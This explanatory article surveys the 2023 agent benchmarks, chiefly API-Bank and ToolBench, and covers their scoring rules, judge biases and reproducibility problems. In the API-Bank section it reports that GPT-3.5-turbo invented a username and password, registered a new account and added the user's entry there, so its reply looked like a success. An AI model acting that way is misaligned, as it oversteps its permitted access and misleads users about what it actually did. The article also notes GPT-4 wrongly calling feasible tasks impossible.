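# The agent benchmarks of 2023: API-Bank, ToolBench, AgentBench, WebArena, GAIA and SWE-bench

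## Why single-response tests could not grade agents

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence systems with one another and over time. An agent is a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) running in a loop in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Between April and November 2023, six teams published benchmarks for agents: API-Bank, ToolBench, AgentBench, WebArena, GAIA and SWE-bench. The tests then in common use graded one response to one prompt, so they could not grade a series of actions that each depend on earlier results.

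### One prompt, one response, one score

*Evaluating Large Language Models* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2023) traces single-response tests from information-extraction contests in the early 1990s, through the question-answering sets of the 2010s, to later suites that combined each model's scores on many tasks into one figure. The survey still lists the evaluation of agents as one of its future directions.

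MMLU is the simplest example of a single-response test. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The tester gives the model a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples, and then a new question with four options. The tester takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates most probable as its answer, and the score is the share of questions answered correctly. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because free text is hard to grade. They also noticed that GPT-3 could state the rule for the order of arithmetic operations but then completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3, which suggests that a model can describe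 a procedure and still fail to carry it out.

HumanEval came closer to real work. It is a set of 164 small programming problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Each problem gives the model the opening line of a function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and the tester runs the code against unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average. This method grades functional correctness, so any program that behaves properly passes, however little it resembles the reference solution. Chen and colleagues had good reason not to grade programs by their textual similarity to the reference, because when they tried it, the scores of working and broken programs overlapped heavily.

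Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it for one problem, the tester draws n samples, counts the c that pass, and computes

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

which is the chance that a random choice of k samples contains at least one that works. The benchmark score is the average over problems. If 20 of 200 samples pass, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 66%. On the full set, OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred.

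The model writes each of those hundred samples separately and never learns which unit test failed, so it cannot fix its mistakes. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that real programmers try code and repair it, and offered repeated sampling as an approximation of that process. HumanEval already graded answers by running them, but it did not test interaction.

### The tool-use wave, late 2022 to mid-2023

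In October 2022, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues) described a prompting pattern that the AgentBench and WebArena teams later drew on for their own test agents. The prompt contains a few worked examples in which a person has written out thoughts, actions and the results of those actions, and the model continues in the same style on a new task. This method beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a simulated household text game, and by 10 points on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The reason for these gains is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) credits the ALFWorld results to the close similarity between the prompt's examples and the task, and finds no benefit from interleaving thought with action.

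In *Toolformer* (February 2023), Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues trained a model to use tools through API calls, which are structured requests to a program, with a name and parameters, that return a result. They had the model insert API calls into ordinary text, kept the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on the text with those calls. It learned to use five tools, including a calculator and a Wikipedia search. In testing, they allowed it only one call per input so that it would not keep calling tools without ever producing an answer.

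Commercial products followed within weeks. On 23 March 2023 OpenAI began to connect ChatGPT to outside services such as Expedia and Instacart. The company explained in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) that a language model by itself can only emit text, and another process has to carry out any instructions in that text. Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, also released in 2023, let a user state a goal and left the model to work out the steps. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) names both among the applications that set off wide public discussion of agents.

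Then, on 13 June, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) gave developers a standard way to do this. A developer describes a function to the model, such as one that takes a city and returns the weather, and the model can reply with the arguments for a call in JSON, a common format for structured data. The developer's code runs the function and passes the result back to the model. The programmer Simon Willison, in *OpenAI: Function calling and other API updates* (2023), described this as effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern.

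### One turn of the loop

In Yao and colleagues' Wikipedia experiments, the model has only three actions. It can search for an article, which returns the first five sentences; look up a string, which returns the next sentence containing it; or finish with an answer. Suppose the task is to find which of two magazines is older. The scaffold, meaning the software around the model, sends it the question, some worked examples and the record so far, which is empty. The model writes a thought (it needs the founding date of the first magazine) and an action (search for that magazine). The scaffold reads the action, passes it to the environment, here Wikipedia, and adds the returned sentences to the record. That completes one turn. The next turn starts with the longer record, and the process repeats until the model finishes or reaches the step limit, which was seven in this experiment.

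At step $t$, the model picks action $a_t$ based on the context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t)$, where each $o$ is an observation from the environment. A thought adds to the context but changes nothing outside it. The complete record of a task is called its trajectory.

A single-response test cannot grade this example, because the first response is a search request, which is neither a right answer nor a wrong one. The request may not even be valid. An agent can ignore the prescribed format, or follow it but name an action that does not exist, and Liu and colleagues count these two failures separately. *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) also considers wrong parameters and calls made in the wrong order, either of which can leave the user's request unmet. MMLU cannot reveal such failures, because its procedure compares the probabilities of four letters and always takes the most probable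 one as the answer.

Mistakes also carry forward, because every later choice depends on a record that contains them. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, the steps are independent, and one wrong step fails the task, its chance of finishing a 20-step task is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. At 99% per step, it is about 82%. Two models that look nearly equal on single steps can therefore perform very differently on whole tasks. Length matters as much. Liu and colleagues estimate that a task takes about 5 turns in their web shop and 35 in their simulated household. At 95% per turn, the chances of finishing would be 77% and 17%.

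The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful, though. If all of an agent's errors fell in the same 5% of tasks, its reliability per step would still average 95%, but it would finish 95% of the tasks. Recovering from errors also changes the completion rate. An agent that notices and repairs half its errors, without needing extra steps, has an effective reliability of 97.5% per step and finishes about 60% of 20-step tasks. Single-step accuracy therefore cannot establish how often an agent finishes, and measuring that requires running all 20 steps.

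Early agents were often bad at recovering when a step failed. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of ReAct's failed trajectories on a question-answering set and attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. In another 23%, a search returned nothing useful and the model then had trouble finding a new line of inquiry. Recovery can be quite simple. *An In-depth Survey of Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Zhao, Jin and Cheng, 2023) gives the example of an agent told to put a baseball bat on a bed. The agent first tries to pick up the bat but can't reach it, so it needs to walk over to it first. In a single-response test, the agent would give the faulty plan and have no chance to correct it.

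An agent must also decide when to stop, which single-response tests don't require. It can give up too soon or continue until it hits the step limit. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, wrongly declared more than half of the feasible tasks impossible when it was instructed to stop if a task was impossible.

Finally, a response doesn't show everything an agent has done. An agent that ordered a book and one that only claimed to can return the same sentence, and only the shop's database shows which one placed the order. An agent can also give a correct answer but delete a file along the way. In its June announcement, OpenAI advised developers to ask the user for confirmation before a model sends an email or makes a purchase, a precaution that makes sense only when a model's output has effects beyond the text.

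### What the earlier interactive tests lacked

All of this was known before 2023, and interactive tests already existed. MiniWoB++ (2018) had agents operate simplified web pages, ALFWorld (2020) turned household chores into a text game, and WebShop (2022) simulated an online store. Mind2Web, also from 2023, used tasks on real websites. Yao and colleagues had already run language models on two of these environments in 2022, so the 2023 criticism of existing tests must be more specific than that they lacked interaction.

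Zhou and colleagues compared seven earlier benchmarks on four properties and found that none had all four: live interaction, a realistic environment, diverse human tasks, and grading by functional correctness. By their account, MiniWoB++ and WebShop had live interaction and graded outcomes, but their settings were simplified and offered little variety. Mind2Web was realistic and varied, but its pages were static captures, so an agent could reach only states that had been saved beforehand, and graders compared its actions with a reference sequence. Such grading penalises an agent for taking a different valid route, much as grading code by textual overlap penalises an unusual but working program.

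Liu and colleagues objected more to the narrowness of existing tests. They argued that text games restrict an agent to a closed list of actions and mostly test common sense, while the richer simulators depend on images, which was a hurdle for the text-only models then in use. Most agent benchmarks also covered a single environment, so a good result was weak evidence of performance in others. AgentBench instead has eight environments, three of them adapted from ALFWorld, WebShop and Mind2Web. For tool use, Li and colleagues wanted to execute the model's calls in a working system and grade them by their effects.

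These are the views of people introducing rival products, and it is no surprise that WebArena has a tick in every column of a comparison its own team drew up. But the columns are reasonable ones, and the particular criticisms are easy to check against the older designs. The six benchmarks divided the work among them as follows:

- April 2023, API-Bank: conversations in which a model has to find and call the right tools from a set of 73.
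- July 2023, WebArena: everyday errands on self-hosted, working copies of websites.
- July 2023, ToolBench: requests that call for some of 16,464 real web APIs.
- August 2023, AgentBench: eight environments, from a command shell to a card game.
- October 2023, SWE-bench: real bug reports and feature requests that a model has to resolve by changing a code repository.
- November 2023, GAIA: questions with short answers that take many steps of searching, reading and calculation to reach.

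## API-Bank and the correctness of API calls

Li and colleagues, a team largely from Alibaba, released a first version of API-Bank in April 2023 with 53 APIs and 264 dialogues containing 568 API calls. Later that year they expanded it to 73 APIs, 314 dialogues and 753 calls. They based the design on interviews with about 500 users and programmed the tools themselves, including tools for alarms, meetings, hotel bookings, bank balances and symptom searches. Many of these tools use small databases. API-Bank has far fewer tools than ToolBench, but because the team built them, testers can reset every database before each dialogue, so the same call always returns the same result.

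The dialogues come in three levels. In Call, the prompt contains the documentation for the APIs the dialogue needs. In Retrieve+Call, the prompt describes only a search tool, which the model has to use to find the other APIs. In Plan+Retrieve+Call, the user makes one request that takes several calls to fulfil, so the model also has to work out which calls to make and in what order.

### A Retrieve+Call item, step by step

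In one published example, a user wants a reminder about a sales report for 3 p.m. on 5 January 2023.

1. The model knows of only one tool, API Search, and calls it with a few keywords. The tool converts the keywords and every API's description into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings. It returns the documentation of the closest match, AddReminder.
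2. AddReminder requires a token, an 18-character code that identifies the user. The model asks the user for a username and password.
3. The model calls GetUserToken with both and receives the token.
4. The model calls AddReminder with the token, the text "sales report" and the time. The tool adds the reminder to the database and returns "success".
5. The model tells the user that the reminder is set.

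An agent would go through all of this in one run, but API-Bank tests Call and Retrieve+Call one API call at a time. The tester gives the model the annotated conversation up to a call and asks for that call alone. For the next call, the tester again supplies the annotated conversation, whatever the model answered before. A model that gets the search in step 1 wrong therefore still sees the right documentation when it has to call AddReminder. *ToolWeave* (2026), which runs the benchmark in the same way, calls this procedure "teacher-forced".

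For most of its dialogues, API-Bank is a single-response test whose answers the tester executes, much like HumanEval. A mistake in one call cannot affect the next, and the score is the percentage of calls that are correct. The Retrieve+Call dialogues contain 2.7 calls on average. If a model got 37% of the calls right and its errors were independent, it would finish only about 7% of these dialogues without a mistake.

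### What counts as a correct call

A call is correct if it makes the same database queries or changes as the annotated call and returns the same result. In practice, each API has its own check. For the search tool, only the result has to match, so the model may use any keywords that lead to it. For an alarm, the time has to match exactly. According to *RubricRefine* (2026), the evaluator first checks that the API's name matches the annotation, then executes the call and applies that API's check. The score is the number of correct calls divided by the total.

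One of GPT-3.5-turbo's failures shows why it helps to check the database. Li and colleagues asked the April version to add an entry to a user's agenda. It did not have the user's login details, so it invented a username and password. When the token request failed, it searched for another tool, found one that registers new accounts, registered the invented account and added the entry there. The final call succeeded, and a grader who read only the model's reply could have thought the task was done, but the user's own agenda was still empty.

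The rule is less fair to a model that takes a different valid route. In the April version, GPT-3.5-turbo made 181 errors on Call, and in 127 of them it made no API call. Some of these responses asked the user to confirm first or announced that a call was coming. Li and colleagues conceded that such replies could be reasonable in an ordinary conversation, but counted them as errors because the prompt had clearly asked for a call. That June, though, OpenAI recommended asking the user to confirm first as a precaution.

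A literal comparison can also reject free text that would serve the user just as well, such as "prepare the sales report" as a label for the reminder. *SMOPD* (2026), a paper on training small models, compared exact matching of names and parameters with a language model's judgments. In some cases, a 3-billion-parameter model had called the right tool but failed the exact match. Of 66 such disagreements, 38 were on the simplest level, where the target is often a short string and a more capable model tends to supply a more specific one.

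API-Bank scores the reply to the user separately, with ROUGE-L. This measure takes the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's reply and the annotated reply, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has $L$ words, the model's reply $n$ and the annotated reply $m$, then in its balanced form

$$P=\frac{L}{n},\qquad R=\frac{L}{m},\qquad \text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

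If the annotated reply is "Your reminder has been added", the reply "The reminder was added" shares two words with it and scores 0.44. "Your reminder has not been added" shares five words and scores 0.91, although it means the opposite. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their annotation is only one of many good replies and treated the measure as provisional.

The reference replies are not always sound either. In the published Plan+Retrieve+Call example, the user asks for a financial analyst's monthly salary after tax. The model finds a salary of $100,000, then finds a tax calculator, and reports the result, $70,000, as monthly pay. Every call is correct by the benchmark's rule, but the $100,000 is almost certainly an annual figure, which would make the answer twelve times too high.

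### The scores of 2023

| Level | Dialogues | Annotated calls | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 214 | 399 | 63.7% | 59.4% |
| Retrieve+Call | 50 | 135 | 37.0% | 38.5% |
| Plan+Retrieve+Call | 50 | 219 | 70.0% | 22.0% |

In the April version, GPT-3 Davinci got two of 399 calls right on Call and two of 135 on Retrieve+Call. Li and colleagues took the jump in scores from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 to mean that an ability to use tools had emerged. The prompts probably account for some of the jump, because the team kept them short and gave no solved examples for these two levels. Davinci was not trained to follow instructions and depended on examples to pick up a format.

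GPT-4's 4.3-point lead over GPT-3.5-turbo on Call is also uncertain, because GPT-3.5-turbo's own score changed by more than that between the April version and the final one. It rose from 54.6% to 59.4%, while its score on Retrieve+Call fell from 40.7% to 38.5%, with the number of calls unchanged. In the meantime, the team had reworded the prompt and OpenAI had updated the model, and either or both may have caused the changes. On Retrieve+Call, the two models differ by only two calls.

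Li and colleagues also tested whether training could make up for a smaller model. They used language models to generate 1,888 dialogues and trained Alpaca, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on them. The resulting model, Lynx-7B, scored 39.6% overall, which they described as approaching GPT-3.5. The training dialogues covered other domains, such as dental costs and nutrition planning, so Lynx had not simply memorised the tools in the test. However, its training did include producing calls in the required format, and GPT-3.5-turbo's most common error in April was to produce no call at all.

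### Why GPT-4 did better on the hardest level

GPT-4 scored 70.0% on Plan+Retrieve+Call and 37.0% on Retrieve+Call, even though the first level is harder because it adds planning to the requirements of the second. Li and colleagues credited GPT-4 with superior planning. A cruder test in the April version of the paper had also suggested this. People played the user in eight scenarios, and the team counted the turns until every required call was complete. GPT-4 needed 58 turns in total, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 79, and humans needed 43.

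Better planning can explain why GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5-turbo by 48 points on Plan+Retrieve+Call, but not why GPT-4 did so much worse on Retrieve+Call, which requires no planning. Failed retrieval accounts for 68% of the GPT-4 errors in the error analysis, so GPT-4's main difficulty was using the search tool. (That share cannot cover the whole benchmark, because GPT-4 made about 145 errors, roughly half of its total, on Call, where there is nothing to retrieve.) The Plan+Retrieve+Call prompt demonstrates the search tool with a worked example in which a model searches for a calculator, reads the documentation and then makes the call. The Retrieve+Call prompt has no example, so a model has to infer from the tool's description that it should search before doing anything else.

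The example is therefore a plausible cause of much of the gap between the levels. GPT-3.5-turbo saw the same example and reached only 22.0%, so the example was not enough on its own. Running the Retrieve+Call items with a worked example would show how much it contributed.

The scores may measure different things. On Plan+Retrieve+Call, 70.0% and 22.0% are exactly 35 and 11 out of 50, while no whole number out of 219 calls gives either figure. This suggests that the team counted completed dialogues there and single calls elsewhere. If so, the contrast is even greater, because completing a whole dialogue is harder than getting one call right.

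With only 50 dialogues, the 95% confidence intervals are wide. The interval for GPT-4's 70.0% is about 56% to 81%. For Retrieve+Call, it is about 25% to 51%, counting each dialogue as one observation because its calls are related. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 33 points.

### Later scores

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives API-Bank scores of 92.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 92.3% for the largest Llama 3 model, 91.3% for GPT-4o and 89.0% for GPT-4. The margins of error are about 3 points, so the test could no longer rank these four. Even the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.6%.

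However, these figures are not directly comparable with the full 2023 results. Meta's error margins fit a test of roughly 390 items, close to the 399 calls of the Call level, so Meta probably left out everything that involved searching. GPT-3.5-turbo's score of 60.9% supports this, since it had scored 59.4% on Call in 2023. If so, GPT-4's 89.0% should be compared with its 2023 Call score of 63.7%. The 25-point rise could come from a newer version of GPT-4, Meta's prompt or both. These results provide no evidence that the leading models had overcome their difficulty with retrieval.

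Researchers still report API-Bank results in 2026, mostly in work on training methods and smaller models, but they run the benchmark in incompatible ways. *ToolWeave* uses Retrieve+Call but gives the model the tools it needs, so the model doesn't have to retrieve them. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) uses API-Bank only to test single calls, while *Bidirectional Semantic Complementary Tool Retrieval for Remote Sensing Agents* (2026) uses the hardest level to compare methods of finding tools. Two small models from *SMOPD* scored 60.8% and 57.8% overall under exact matching. These scores are near GPT-4's from 2023, but *SMOPD* used 597 items, and fewer of them came from the two harder levels than the number of calls Li and colleagues had at those levels.

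### The Berkeley leaderboard and τ-bench

For single calls, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) has largely replaced API-Bank. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls BFCL a widely used reference point. Much of the test can be graded without working tools. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains that the grader parses each call into a syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments and their values. Two calls therefore match if they differ only in formatting or in the order of named arguments, but a call with a value of the wrong type fails. BFCL also includes requests that none of the available functions suits, where the right response is to make no call.

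The top scores on the early BFCL were about as close together as those on API-Bank. In Meta's 2024 results, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 85.9% on BFCL and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leader, scored 90.2%. BFCL's third version added multi-turn conversations, in which the grader executes the model's calls and gives credit only if every step is right. Some of these conversations leave out a parameter or function the model needs, so a model can no longer succeed by always producing a call. *MAVEN* (2026) objects that comparing syntax trees may still miss whether a call means the right thing, which is also the weakness of exact matching in API-Bank.

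τ-bench departs further from API-Bank's design. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, put the model in a conversation with a simulated customer, played by another language model, and gave it tools and a set of company rules to follow. There is no annotated history to put the model back on track. The grader compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in, so the route does not matter. This works because, as *MUA-RL* (2025) notes, each of the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks has a single correct outcome under the rules.

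The team also introduced pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, where HumanEval's pass@k requires only one success. A model that succeeds 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, has a pass^8 of 43%. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 in retail was below 25%. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) puts the average τ-bench task at 3.0 reference calls, compared with 2.4 per dialogue in API-Bank. GPT-4o scored 91.3% on API-Bank in Meta's run, so the number of calls is unlikely to explain why τ-bench was hard. In τ-bench, the model also had to get the details from a customer, follow the rules and continue from its own earlier mistakes.

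*On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) summarises criticisms that τ-bench covers too few domains and that its simulated customers may not behave like real ones. τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools, so the agent sometimes has to guide the customer through a repair that the agent cannot do itself.

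## ToolBench and 16,464 real web APIs

ToolBench, built by a team largely from Tsinghua University, uses real web APIs, whereas API-Bank's team built its own tools. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) collected 16,464 working APIs, had ChatGPT write requests for them, and used the results both to train a model and to test it. In May 2023, Xu and colleagues published an unrelated benchmark, also called ToolBench, that covers 232 APIs from eight tools.

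### How ChatGPT built the dataset

ToolBench's APIs come from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers publish APIs. A tool there can contain several APIs, such as one that fetches the latest headlines and one that searches old articles. Qin and colleagues downloaded the documentation of 10,853 tools, which contained 53,190 APIs. They called each API and discarded those that failed, responded too slowly, or returned error messages or raw web pages. They kept 16,464 APIs, 31% of the total, from 3,451 tools.

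ChatGPT, in this case GPT-3.5-turbo, then wrote the instructions, which are the requests an agent has to fulfil. For each batch, the prompt contained the documentation of a few APIs and three examples by human writers, and told ChatGPT to write ten requests that each needed two to five APIs. There are three sets:

- I1 has 87,413 instructions that use several APIs of a single tool.
- I2 has 84,815 instructions that combine tools from the same category. RapidAPI has 49 categories, such as finance and weather.
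- I3 has 25,251 instructions that combine tools from the same collection. Collections are narrower groups, such as database APIs, and RapidAPI has more than 500 of them.

The team combined related tools because a random selection rarely suits a single natural request. Some combinations are still strange. In one example from the prompt, a user who wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe and hold a party for it needs cat facts, basketball news and a hotel in Houston. ChatGPT also had to invent the details the APIs required, such as street and IP addresses. An API that looks up customer numbers can't find an invented one, so some instructions may have had no solution from the start.

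In the last stage, ChatGPT searched for a solution path for each instruction, a sequence of API calls that fulfils it. ToolBench includes the 126,486 instructions for which ChatGPT found one, about 64% of the total, and records 469,585 real API calls.

### Searching for a solution with DFSDT

ReAct follows a single path, so a model can get stuck after one mistake, and Qin and colleagues found that even GPT-4 often failed to find a solution this way. They therefore developed a search method called DFSDT, short for depth-first search-based decision tree, which lets the model abandon a path and try another. On the request about the cat, it might work like this:

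1. The scaffold sends ChatGPT the request, the documentation of the APIs and two extra functions, one for finishing with an answer and one for giving up. This is the root of the tree.
2. ChatGPT calls the API for cat facts. The call and its response become a new node below the root.
3. ChatGPT asks for news from one particular basketball site, but gets the site's name wrong and receives an error. This becomes the next node.
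4. ChatGPT sees no way forward and calls the function for giving up.
5. The scaffold returns to the node with the cat facts and asks for another action. The prompt lists what ChatGPT has already tried from that point and tells it to do something different.
6. ChatGPT calls the API for all basketball news, which works. It goes on to find a hotel and finishes with an answer.

Under ReAct, the attempt would have ended at step 4.

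A textbook depth-first search would create several child nodes at each step, rank them and explore the best one first. Ranking $n$ nodes takes on the order of $n \log n$ pairwise comparisons, each of which would be another paid request to ChatGPT. Qin and colleagues noticed that the first node usually ranked highest, so DFSDT skips the ranking and creates a second child only if the first fails. If no node fails, DFSDT makes the same calls as ReAct.

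When the search goes back to an earlier step, it can't undo the real API calls made since then. If an agent books a hotel and then tries another branch, the first booking still stands. This matters little for looking up news, but it limits where the method is safe to use.

DFSDT also makes more requests to the model than a single ReAct run, so it might have done better simply by having more chances. To test this, Qin and colleagues ran ReAct repeatedly until it had cost as much as DFSDT, and counted an instruction as passed if any of the attempts succeeded. All three methods used ChatGPT:

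| Method | I1 | I2 | I3 | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 37.8% | 40.6% | 27.6% | 35.3% |
| Repeated ReAct, equal cost | 49.4% | 49.4% | 34.6% | 44.5% |
| DFSDT | 58.0% | 70.6% | 62.8% | 63.8% |

Extra attempts account for 9 points of the 28-point gain, and the other 19 come from how DFSDT uses those attempts. A new ReAct run starts from scratch, without the earlier successful calls or any record of what failed. DFSDT keeps the successful calls and shows the model what failed. This should help most on long tasks, and DFSDT's advantage over repeated ReAct was indeed greatest on I3. However, the comparison depends on what counts as a pass, and ToolBench's definition turned out to favour DFSDT.

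### ToolLLaMA and its retriever

Qin and colleagues used the solution paths to train LLaMA-2, Meta's open model, in its 7-billion-parameter version. They called the result ToolLLaMA and tested it on new instructions, some of which involved tools or whole categories of tools that were absent from its training data. The win rate in this table is the share of comparisons in which ChatGPT, acting as the judge, preferred a model's work to that of ChatGPT with ReAct:

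| Model | Pass rate, ReAct | Pass rate, DFSDT | Win rate, DFSDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 57.2% | 71.1% | 70.4% |
| ToolLLaMA | 29.0% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| ChatGPT | 40.2% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| Text-Davinci-003 | 16.5% | 43.1% | 46.3% |
| Claude 2 | 6.8% | 22.6% | 43.5% |
| Vicuna and Alpaca | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ChatGPT with DFSDT passed more often than GPT-4 with ReAct, so on this measure the search method mattered more than the choice between the two models. ToolLLaMA slightly outscored ChatGPT, which had generated ToolLLaMA's training data. Vicuna and Alpaca, also fine-tuned from LLaMA but for general conversation, did not pass any instructions.

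In all of these runs, the scaffold gave the model the APIs that ChatGPT was given when it wrote the instruction, so the model chose from a handful of APIs rather than all 16,464. For the harder version of the task, Qin and colleagues trained a retriever, a small model that matches instructions to APIs by their embeddings. API-Bank's search tool matches keywords to APIs in the same way. They measured the retriever with NDCG, a score that is higher when relevant results are nearer the top of the list. On the first five results, it scored 84.9 out of 100, compared with 45.4 for OpenAI's general-purpose embeddings and 17.0 for a standard keyword search.

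ToolLLaMA passed 67.3% of instructions with the retriever's top five APIs, slightly more than with the original APIs. This is odd, because the original APIs were supposed to be the right ones. Qin and colleagues suggested that the retriever had found better APIs for the same tasks, but the result may instead come from how ToolBench graded answers.

### How ToolEval counts a pass

ToolBench has no answer key because the data behind live APIs changes and an instruction may have countless valid solutions. Qin and colleagues instead had ChatGPT judge each solution path, in an evaluator they called ToolEval. It first checks whether the instruction is solvable with the APIs the agent has. An instruction counts as unsolvable if none of those APIs is relevant or if it contains something invalid, such as a false email address.

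For a solvable instruction, an agent passes if its final answer completely resolves the instruction. It also passes if it tries all the APIs, gets no useful information and then gives up or admits that it can't help. It fails if it gives up early or leaves useful information unused. For an unsolvable instruction, the agent passes if it gives up, refuses or finds an answer that works, and fails only if it falsely claims success. ChatGPT judges each solution path at least four times, and the majority verdict counts.

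This leniency is reasonable, because an agent shouldn't lose points when a weather service is down. But it means the pass rate counts both the instructions an agent fulfilled and those it had an acceptable excuse for not fulfilling, and users would care a great deal about the difference.

Du, Wei and Zhang (2024), in *AnyTool*, showed how far this could inflate a score. By their account, an unsolvable instruction always counted as a pass, which is even more generous than the published rules. If $N$ instructions are judged unsolvable, $S$ solved and $U$ unsolved, the pass rate is

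$$R=\frac{N+S}{N+S+U}$$

Suppose a retriever returns irrelevant APIs for 60 of 100 instructions, and the agent solves 10 of the other 40. If the judge declares the first 60 unsolvable, they count as passes, and the agent's pass rate is 70%. When Du and colleagues supplied APIs at random, their judge, GPT-4, declared nearly every instruction unsolvable, and the pass rate was 99.0%.

To remedy this, they went through the instructions by hand, kept those that some APIs in the collection could resolve, and counted only solved ones as passes. The agent in the example would then score 10%. Under this rule, ToolLLaMA with DFSDT scored 25.6% with the original APIs and 22.9% with the retriever. The retriever had lost its earlier small advantage, as one would expect if some of its passes had come from irrelevant APIs. It was still far more useful than OpenAI's embeddings, with which ToolLLaMA scored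 8.5%.

The rule also favoured DFSDT. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) ran ChatGPT three times with each method on the same 200 instructions. On average, DFSDT passed 51% and ReAct (which they label CoT) passed 34%. But ToolEval marked about the same number of instructions as solved, roughly 20 per run with DFSDT and 18 with ReAct. The gap came from the instructions it marked as unsolvable, about 60 with DFSDT and 31 with ReAct, although both methods were given the same instructions. This may be because DFSDT leaves a longer trail of failed calls, which makes a task look hopeless. Qin and colleagues' equal-cost comparison used the same kind of pass rate, so part of DFSDT's 19-point advantage there may have come from the same effect.

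The win rate has a similar bias. A path that passes beats one that fails. If both pass or both fail, ChatGPT chooses between them using criteria such as the completeness and accuracy of the answer and how well it explains any failure. One criterion favours the path that tried more potentially useful APIs, which helps methods that explore several branches. Ties count as half a win.

### When ChatGPT is author, contestant and judge

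To check ToolEval, Qin and colleagues had people grade solution paths for 300 instructions. ToolEval agreed with them on 87.1% of pass verdicts and 80.3% of preferences. About two-thirds of these paths passed in the main results, so the agreement on pass verdicts is well above the 56% or so expected if two judges each passed two-thirds at random. But a person who follows the rules will also pass a well-founded refusal, so agreement doesn't show that the rules measure success. Qin and colleagues also found that human experts often disagreed about which of two paths was better. OpenBMB, which publishes ToolBench, warns on its leaderboard page that automatic evaluators can be wrong.

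Guo and colleagues got a worse result when three people rechecked the judge, GPT-3.5-turbo. It was right 65% of the time about whether a task was solvable, 68% about whether an answer solved it, and 56% about which of two answers was better. GPT-4 Turbo scored 80%, 74% and 78%. The last two tests had only 50 questions each, so GPT-4 Turbo's lead in judging whether an answer solved the task amounts to three questions. Its 22-point lead in comparing answers is stronger evidence that GPT-3.5-turbo was a poor judge.

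The agreement figures also don't show whether ToolEval's mistakes favoured particular models. ChatGPT wrote the test instructions, produced the solution paths used to train ToolLLaMA, was one of the models tested, and judged the results. The instructions may suit ChatGPT's way of using tools, and the judge may favour ToolLLaMA's answers because they resemble its own. About 13% of verdicts were in dispute, so even a slight bias could account for ToolLLaMA's lead of 1.9 points over ChatGPT.

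Qin and colleagues reported one result that did not depend on ChatGPT's judgment. It came from APIBench, which tests whether a model can choose and call machine-learning models from public libraries and grades the calls by comparing syntax trees. ToolLLaMA had not been trained on any of APIBench's APIs. With its retriever, it got 51.2% of the calls right for one library, while Gorilla, a model trained specifically for APIBench, got 50.0% with a keyword search. When both were given the correct API, Gorilla led by 93.0% to 85.9%. ToolLLaMA had therefore learned something about calling unfamiliar APIs, regardless of how reliable its pass rate on ToolBench was.

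### What happened to the live APIs

Within months, Guo and colleagues could not reproduce ToolBench's results. When they reran the first group of test instructions, ToolLLaMA with DFSDT fell from 57.0% to 34.0%. They then had GPT-4 Turbo write a test call for each of the 16,464 APIs. Only 44.4% of the calls succeeded, while 6.4% failed because the benchmark's key no longer had permission and 49.2% failed for other reasons.

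Decay explains only part of this. More than half of the failures in the 49.2% were parsing errors caused by how ToolBench had processed the documentation, which Guo and colleagues later fixed. Without these errors, about 40% of the calls still failed, a serious loss for APIs that had all passed a test in 2023. It is also doubtful that missing APIs explain ToolLLaMA's fall, since ChatGPT with DFSDT fell only from 54.5% to 53.2% in the same rerun. The team later found faults in the code it had used to run ToolLLaMA, and these may have contributed.

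StableToolBench was their attempt to rescue the benchmark. When an agent makes a call, the server first looks for the same call in a store of about 165,000 earlier responses. If there is none, it tries the real API. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo reads the API's documentation and up to five real responses and writes a plausible reply. The server then saves whatever it returned, so the next agent to make that call gets the same answer. The store covered about 97% of calls from models whose earlier runs had helped to fill it, and 76% of calls from a newer version of GPT-3.5-turbo with DFSDT.

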